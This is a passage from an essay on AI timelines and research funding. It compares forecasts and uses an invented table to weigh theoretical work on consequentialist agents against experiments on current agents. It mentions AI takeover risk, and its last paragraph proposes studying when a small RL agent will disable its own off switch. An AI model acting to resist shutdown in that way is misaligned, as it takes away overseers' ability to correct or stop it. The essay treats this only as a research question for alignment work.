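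Alexander has a good answer to the objection that a new paradigm would take years to develop. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power. He also expects them to ignore alternatives as long as scaling language models works. If scaling stops working, he predicts a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have, and then renewed progress.

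This weakens the case for postponing research, but also the case for studying only language models. Dangerous systems may not resemble current ones even if they arrive early. If somebody invented a very different agent in 2029 and a large company scaled it up within a year, much of the experimental work on language models might not apply to it, and theoretical work that began in 2026 would be far from finished.

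### What forecasters expect

Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), collects several forecasts. They differ widely, partly because they are about different events:

- On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period. The community's estimate is still very broad.
- Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
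- Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.
- Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord calls this a good example of long timelines.

Each forecaster is also very uncertain. Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely year but gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, and Ord's runs from 3 to 100 years. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Broad Timelines* points out that the AI Futures Project's forecasts for superintelligence are broader still. Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles are 2027 and 2195, and those of his colleague Eli Lifland are 2028 and 2165.

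None of these is a forecast of consequentialist agents. An AI could match experts at every task on a list by doing what experts would do, and an agent that plans well enough to be dangerous at hacking could arrive long before AI can do all remote work. The closest to one is Byrnes's guess that superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he adds that it might take more or less time.

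A funder who uses one of the published forecasts therefore also has to judge what kind of system will arrive. If she gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, and thinks an AGI that early would have a 50% chance of being a consequentialist agent, her probability of such an agent by 2030 is 15%. The 50% may be different for later dates.

### Acting on a wide range of dates

Ord argues that everyone should take the whole range of arrival dates seriously, because well-informed people disagree so much. He warns against using the uncertainty to justify assuming whichever credible date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, since they probably won't until the event is about to happen.

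He recommends hedging against an early arrival, when the world will be least prepared. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on an early arrival rather than just hedging against it. He has written books, and reckons that one takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within that time, so the risk of being too late reduces a book's expected value by only a fifth. He guesses that, after allowing for timelines, someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026, he still thought that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

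A respondent to *Broad Timelines* agrees that the range of possible arrival dates is wide but thinks most people should focus on the early part of it. He gives AI a 25% chance of fully automating AI research and development within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also expects work aimed at an early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at a late arrival would be if AI comes early. On his figures, a five-year project would lose half its expected value, though some very good projects could still be worth doing.

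The best arrival date to prepare for depends on how much good the preparation would do, as well as on how likely the date is. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. They argue that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. By their estimates, a future without a takeover is worth 30–50% more with automation in 2035 than in 2027. If both dates were equally likely, a researcher who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world should focus on 2027 only if she could cut it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points or so there.

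Taylor and MacAskill think that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Funders should aim closer to 2035, because new organisations need time to learn to spend large sums well. They admit they might have ranked the dates differently on another day, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight.

They also suggest that today's paradigm may be unusually safe, since models learn much about human values from text. A system that learned from scratch to win strategy games would be harder to align. If AI arrives soon, it will probably come from today's paradigm. The later it arrives, the more likely the dangerous systems are to be consequentialist agents of a different design. Slow theoretical work therefore benefits from a late arrival, because researchers have time to finish it and the agents it studies are more likely to exist.

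### An invented allocation

An example with invented numbers shows how the three readings of "regardless of timelines" come apart. A funder can support slow theoretical work on consequentialist agents or experimental work on current agents. The table gives the value of the first unit of each:

| Arrival | Slow theory | Work on current agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2035 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2050 | 2 | 0.2 |

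If she gives the three dates probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, theory is better on average:

$$\text{theory: } 0.3(0.1) + 0.4(1) + 0.3(2) = 1.03$$

$$\text{current agents: } 0.3(1) + 0.4(0.6) + 0.3(0.2) = 0.60$$

With probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, theory loses by 0.47 to 0.84. Neither kind of work is best in every timeline, so the strongest reading of "regardless of timelines" is false for both. Which kind is best on average depends on the forecast, so a priority based on the middle reading still depends on timelines.

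Research on consequentialist agents as a whole does better than either of its parts, because the better of the two is worth at least 1 at every date. A claim about the whole subject can therefore hold across timelines even when a claim about one method doesn't. But misuse research would also have its own value at each date, and nothing in the table suggests that those values are lower.

A funder who wants to maximise impact should not avoid forecasting by choosing the option she would regret least, because that ignores the odds. If she chooses theory and AI arrives in 2028, she loses 0.9 compared with the better choice. If she chooses current agents and AI arrives in 2050, she loses 1.8. Avoiding the larger regret therefore means choosing theory, even when she is 70% sure that the theory will come too late. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists minimising regret, when one should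 be maximising impact, as a common mistake.

Suppose she can now split ten units between the two kinds of work instead of having to choose one. Returns diminish, so the second unit of either kind is worth half as much as the first, the third is worth a third as much as the first, and so on. At odds of 30/40/30, she should give six units to theory and four to current agents. At 70/20/10, she should give three to theory and seven to current agents, so even this large change in the forecast moves only three units.

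A mixture also loses less when her odds are wrong. If she splits the money six to four and the right odds were 70/20/10, she gets about 95% of the best possible value. Spending everything on theory would have got her less than half.

Diminishing returns also make the weakest reading hold, but only barely. If she knew AI would arrive in 2028, her tenth unit of work on current agents would be worth 0.1, the same as her first unit of theory. If she knew it would arrive in 2050, her tenth unit of theory and her first unit of work on current agents would both be worth 0.2. Both kinds of work are therefore worth some effort in every timeline, but with a smaller budget or slightly lower values, one of them would get no effort in the earliest and latest timelines.

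An obvious weakness of the model is that returns may rise before they fall. A single theorist with one year of funding may achieve almost nothing, while a team with ten years of secure funding may achieve a lot. In that case, it would be better to fund one proper theory group than to scatter small grants. The ten units also have to represent the whole field's spending. If other funders already pay for nine units of work on current agents and none of theory, the next unit should go to theory even at odds of 70/20/10.

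### Signs that should change the mixture

Small changes in forecasts shouldn't change research priorities much. If the two later dates keep their relative odds of four to three, the first unit of theory remains more valuable than the first unit of work on current agents until the probability of arrival in 2028 passes about 53%. A survey that moves the median forecast from 2047 to 2045 is no reason to reorganise a research programme, but evidence that doubles the chance of arrival within three years could be.

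More research effort should go to current agents if language models start to complete long research projects with little human help, especially on problems unlike those in their training. That would make it more likely that consequentialist agents will arrive early and that they will descend from today's systems. The case would be stronger still if safety methods developed on language models also worked on agents like DreamerV3, because the same experiments would then be useful even if consequentialist agents arrived later.

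Conversely, if language models stop improving much with more computing power and companies move their largest training runs to agents that learn continually from their own experience, funders should move money to theory about such agents and to experiments on small versions of them. If Alexander is right that companies would switch within months, funders can't wait for the switch to train people who understand these agents, so they should keep at least one good group working on them now.

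Funding for theory should also depend on results. A group studying how agents respond to correction could, within a few years, derive a testable prediction about when a small RL agent will disable its own off switch. Several successful predictions would justify more funding even if forecast arrival dates moved earlier, because part of the theory would already be usable. If after five years the group has produced only more definitions, its funders should probably move most of the money to experiments.
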